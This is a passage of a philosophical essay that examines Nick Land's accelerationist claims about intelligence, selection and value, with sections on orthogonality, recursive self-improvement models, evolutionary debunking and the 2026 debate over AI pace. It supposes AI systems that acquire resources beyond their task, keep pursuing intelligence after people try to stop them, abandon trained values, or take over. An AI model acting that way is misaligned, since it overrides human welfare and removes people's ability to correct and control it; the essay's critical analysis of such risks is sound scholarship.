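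We can conclude that the winners' goal is good only if we add the premise that whatever wins is good, or that whatever capable minds agree on is good. Land comes close to supplying such a premise, since he uses "good" to mean self-improving and, when argument can't settle a dispute, asks which side will win.

A participant in a related discussion suggested a test for the view that winning makes a thing good. Competition might favour minds like locusts, which do little except spread and consume energy, and anyone who holds this view would have to welcome a universe full of them. The participant suspected that some early supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, would do so because they equated goodness with producing entropy. People who object to such a universe are using some other standard, such as a preference for intelligence, which the prediction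 about winning does not support.

In the discussion under lumpenspace's essay, a critic of Land tried to set out the reasoning behind his view, and a more sympathetic reader revised it:

1. For a wide variety of goals, aligning a machine to the goal would prevent it from getting smarter.
2. Goodness comes from getting smarter.
3. So for a wide variety of goals, aligning a machine to the goal is bad.

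The reader made an exception for the goal of getting smarter, and perhaps for goals highly compatible with it.

The first premise depends on what "prevent" means. The critic used "alignment" to mean building a mind that can grow without limit and still pursue its goal, which makes the premise look false by definition. The reader explained that a machine aligned to paperclips would sometimes have to choose between paperclips and intelligence, and would choose paperclips. The same is true of almost any goal. A machine that spends a tenth of its resources on running hospitals and the rest on its own mind grows more slowly than it could, but this is bad overall only if the lost growth is worth more than the patients.

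If "prevent" means stopping growth altogether, the premise covers far fewer goals. Even a paperclip machine could wait until near the end of the universe to make its paperclips. The reader called this possibility an edge case for Land's view.

The second premise is also ambiguous, because more of an ingredient doesn't necessarily improve what is made from it, just as more flour doesn't necessarily make a better loaf. The reader mentioned the view that intelligence is one ingredient of human values and that the others are more or less random. The critic objected to "random" because the other ingredients come from our history and matter to us. Either way, a goal that limits one ingredient might protect another.

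### Whether values must be universal

The two also disagreed about whether values have to be universal to count. The critic said they don't. According to the reader, Land complains that calling our values good isn't very convincing if "good" only means close to our own values. A paperclip maker could say the same about its values.

The reader compared goodness to arithmetic. Whether a value is good doesn't depend on whether it seems good to us, just as the answer to a sum doesn't depend on what it seems to be.

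This comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't support convergence as the standard, because a wrong answer to a sum would still be wrong if every mind agreed on it. Calling a value "universal" can mean either that every mind holds it or that it covers everyone. For example, a rule against torture could protect every creature that feels pain even if no paperclip-maximizing AI adopted it.

Agreement might still be *evidence* of goodness. If ten people separately add up a column of figures and get the same total, it is probably right, because the best explanation of their agreement is that the total is correct. But if a tyrant kills everyone who doesn't answer "twelve", the survivors will agree on twelve whether or not that is correct. Selection among machines is like the tyrant's killings unless there is some reason to think good values help a machine win.

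The critic accepted that looking for general principles can usefully correct one's values, but asked how it could lead someone to give up every value that isn't universal. The reader didn't claim to go that far, and distinguished what is good from what they want and from what is universal. They admitted they preferred "intelligence is good" to "human intelligence is good" partly because it fitted better with what they felt, but the critic can defend human values in the same way.

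### From a good to a goal

If intelligence is good in itself, the exception in the syllogism supports making it an AI's goal. The argument assumes that the best way to promote a good thing is to build a powerful agent that aims at it.

Yudkowsky supplies a version of this assumption when he argues that valuable things come about because some agent that values them works to create them. But he means the whole range of human values, and this machine would have only one of them. Even if a point of intelligence is worth as much as a point of welfare, a machine that cares only about intelligence will destroy fifty points of welfare to gain one of intelligence. Aiming at a good can also fail to produce it, as when someone tries hard to fall asleep, and rewards meant to promote intelligence can promote something else.

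The right goal also depends on what the machine is for. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) say that designers might align an AI with people's preferences, the result of a procedure such as a referendum, or a moral standard. The standard could be direct, such as benefiting all sentient beings, or indirect, such as following the true moral theory, whatever it is. Dale and Saad see nothing obviously wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, provided it can't significantly affect anyone else. But a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims.

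"Increase intelligence" is a direct moral standard, and it would be a strange one for a program that books flights, even if intelligence were the greatest good in the universe. People could also promote intelligence through machines with other goals, such as a tutor whose goal is to help pupils understand fractions.

### From a common means to a bad outcome

Even if most goals give a machine reason to become more intelligent, it doesn't follow that an intelligence explosion would be bad, though people who worry about AI sometimes draw that conclusion. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria has the same reason to become more intelligent as one whose goal is to make paperclips, so the argument also needs a claim about what the machines will do with their intelligence.

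The argument that an intelligence explosion would be bad relies on several premises. Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds don't share human values. Bostrom argues that resources are useful for nearly any goal, so a powerful machine may take what people need. The argument also assumes that losing what people value would be a disaster. Most people accept that, but Land doesn't, and no theorem about instrumental convergence could persuade him.

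Even if one accepts the orthogonality thesis, the chance of a disaster depends on which goals machines actually acquire, not just on which are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that confusing the two may lead people to give AI work too much priority.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has an 80 percent chance of seeking far more intelligence. If it does, it has a 30 percent chance of having a goal that conflicts with human welfare, and in that case people have a 50 percent chance of failing to stop it. The chance of a disaster by this route is

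$$0.8\times0.3\times0.5=0.12$$

A 12 percent chance would already be frightening. But results about instrumental convergence are mainly evidence about the first number, and raising that number to 100 percent would only bring the total to 15 percent. Raising the second number from 30 to 60 percent would double the total.

### From motives to forecasts

Showing that no AI seeks intelligence for its own sake would rule out an intelligence explosion only if an explosion needs a machine that wants one. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace comes close to saying that it does when he calls an explosion "the emergence of the very drives that make intelligence explosive".

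But people can also use machines to design better ones, as Good noted in 1959, and AI companies now do something similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its AI systems. It adds that an AI able to design its own successor without help doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates under closer direction in more than 90 percent of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

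None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that a fully autonomous AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. The figures are also hard to check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

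Economists can model such a process without mentioning motives at all. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a loop. More efficient algorithms let developers build more capable AIs with the same computing power, and more capable AIs help to find further improvements to the algorithms. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it improves, and $C$ the AIs' capability. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1 percent. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, progress keeps speeding up when

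$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the second is their indirect effect through more capable AIs. Suppose the two terms are 0.5 and 0.4. Their sum is 0.9, so each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 7 percent, and the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. If AIs become more useful to researchers and the second term rises to 0.64, the sum is 1.14, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 10 percent.

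For a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their estimate since the launch of coding agents is about 9 percent, though they think it has been increasing. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for something more extreme, capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.)

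The difference between 9 and 15 deserves little weight. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists call the calibration very loose. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could stop an acceleration early, but the economists say they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

The model also includes an economic loop. More capable AIs earn more money, which buys more chips, which make the next AIs more capable. A shop that pays for a chatbot to handle complaints contributes to this loop, even if nobody at the shop wants an intelligence explosion.

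*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition using a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into research compared with how fast further progress becomes harder. An AI industry could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress quickly without crossing it. In this model, AI improvements can build on each other even if no AI wants anything.

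The machines' motives would still affect whether people could end the process. As long as people assign the research, they can stop assigning it, but a machine that sought intelligence on its own initiative might try to continue.

### From origins to authority

The fifth inference is that if natural selection produced our values, they aren't a legitimate standard for judging what selection produces next. It starts from a claim in Land's post "Hell-Baked" that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning the carnage of natural selection. The inference assumes that a product can't judge its source, which isn't true in general, since a court can rule against the government that appointed its judges.

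Evolutionary debunking arguments offer a better premise. Dale and Saad introduce them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab is native there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced the belief either way. Debunkers say natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped our values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

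Narrow versions of the argument challenge particular values, such as self-interest, the desire for retribution, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Broad versions, such as those of Joyce and Sharon Street, challenge all moral values.

A narrow version of the argument could help those who would welcome machine successors. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with them. That would be a reason to distrust the bias and perhaps to count digital minds' preferences.

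But debunking also works against the values that selection would favour next. Suppose competition leaves only machines that want more intelligence. They would agree because wanting intelligence helped them survive, and it would have helped whether or not intelligence is good. If an origin in selection discredits a parent's love for a child, it discredits the machines' goal as well. A supporter of Land can't use this argument against human values and then cite the outcome of selection as a guide to what is good.

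The supporter might answer that the winning machines would be more intelligent and so better judges. Intelligence does help with many kinds of truth. For example, a machine that misjudges the strength of steel will build bridges that fall down. This extends to morality only if moral truths affect which machines win, or at least if the winners could discover those truths by other means. Moral realists may be able to defend the second possibility, but a machine's survival doesn't establish it.

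The broadest version supports no position, because if we can't trust any value judgement, we can't trust "intelligence is good" or "we should follow selection" either. Dale and Saad note that even a plan to align AI with whatever the true moral theory says would fail, because choosing that plan is itself a value judgement.

One reply is that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Explaining how a rule of etiquette arose doesn't debunk it. Street takes roughly this view, and it would protect many human values from debunking, although Dale and Saad doubt that it would protect them completely. It would also make the inference fail in a different way, because values with an evolutionary origin could then have as much authority as any values can.

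A debunking argument could also change an AI's goals, even if the argument is unsound. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that was well aligned in training might encounter such arguments after release and drop the values its makers gave it. Hiding the arguments might backfire, since the AI could notice the gap and infer that its makers feared it would change its mind. Training it to accept every such argument would be no safer. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, one way of dealing with uncertainty between moral views.

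### Tests of models and the debate over pace

AI developers already deal with the two questions in different ways. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. METR's note cites the cards for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as sources of data on how much AI helps with AI research. If a test showed that a model tries to get more computing power than its task needs, people who want faster progress and people who want a pause should be able to agree on that result.

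People may disagree about how to handle an AI's instrumental goals. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) argues that we should treat them as features to manage rather than failures to eliminate. It borrows Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only for a given end. Someone who wants to build a house, for example, needs suitable materials such as bricks. Similarly, an AI with a long-term task and scarce resources may need to acquire more resources, even if no designer told it to.

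Other tendencies arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie thinks designers can't foresee every such accident in a complicated system, so they should shape its goals, limits and surroundings to keep its behaviour acceptable. For example, a shorter planning horizon would give the system less need to acquire resources.

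"Necessity" is too strong for many cases, since extra resources often help with a task without being essential. And shortening a machine's horizon so that it no longer needs extra resources looks more like eliminating an instrumental goal than managing it. Fourie doesn't ask anyone to accept harmful behaviour, but his case for managing troublesome tendencies depends on the judgement that the machines are worth having. Even if every machine of a certain kind will have such a tendency, people could decide not to build that kind.

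That judgement is part of the 2026 debate over how fast AI should advance. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the responses. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

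Some of this is a disagreement about facts, such as how risky the systems are and whether companies can control them. But people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the pace. Suppose a good future for people is worth 100 points, and moving fast instead of slowly brings benefits worth 1 point but adds a probability $r$ that machines take over. If a future run by those machines is worth $m$ points, moving fast is better when

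$$r\,(100-m)<1$$

Someone who thinks the machines' future would be worthless should accept an added risk of less than 1 percent, while someone who thinks it would be worth 60 points should accept up to 2.5 percent. Evidence about the machines' goals affects $r$. It may also affect $m$ by showing what sort of future they would create, but people still need a standard of value to put a number on that future.
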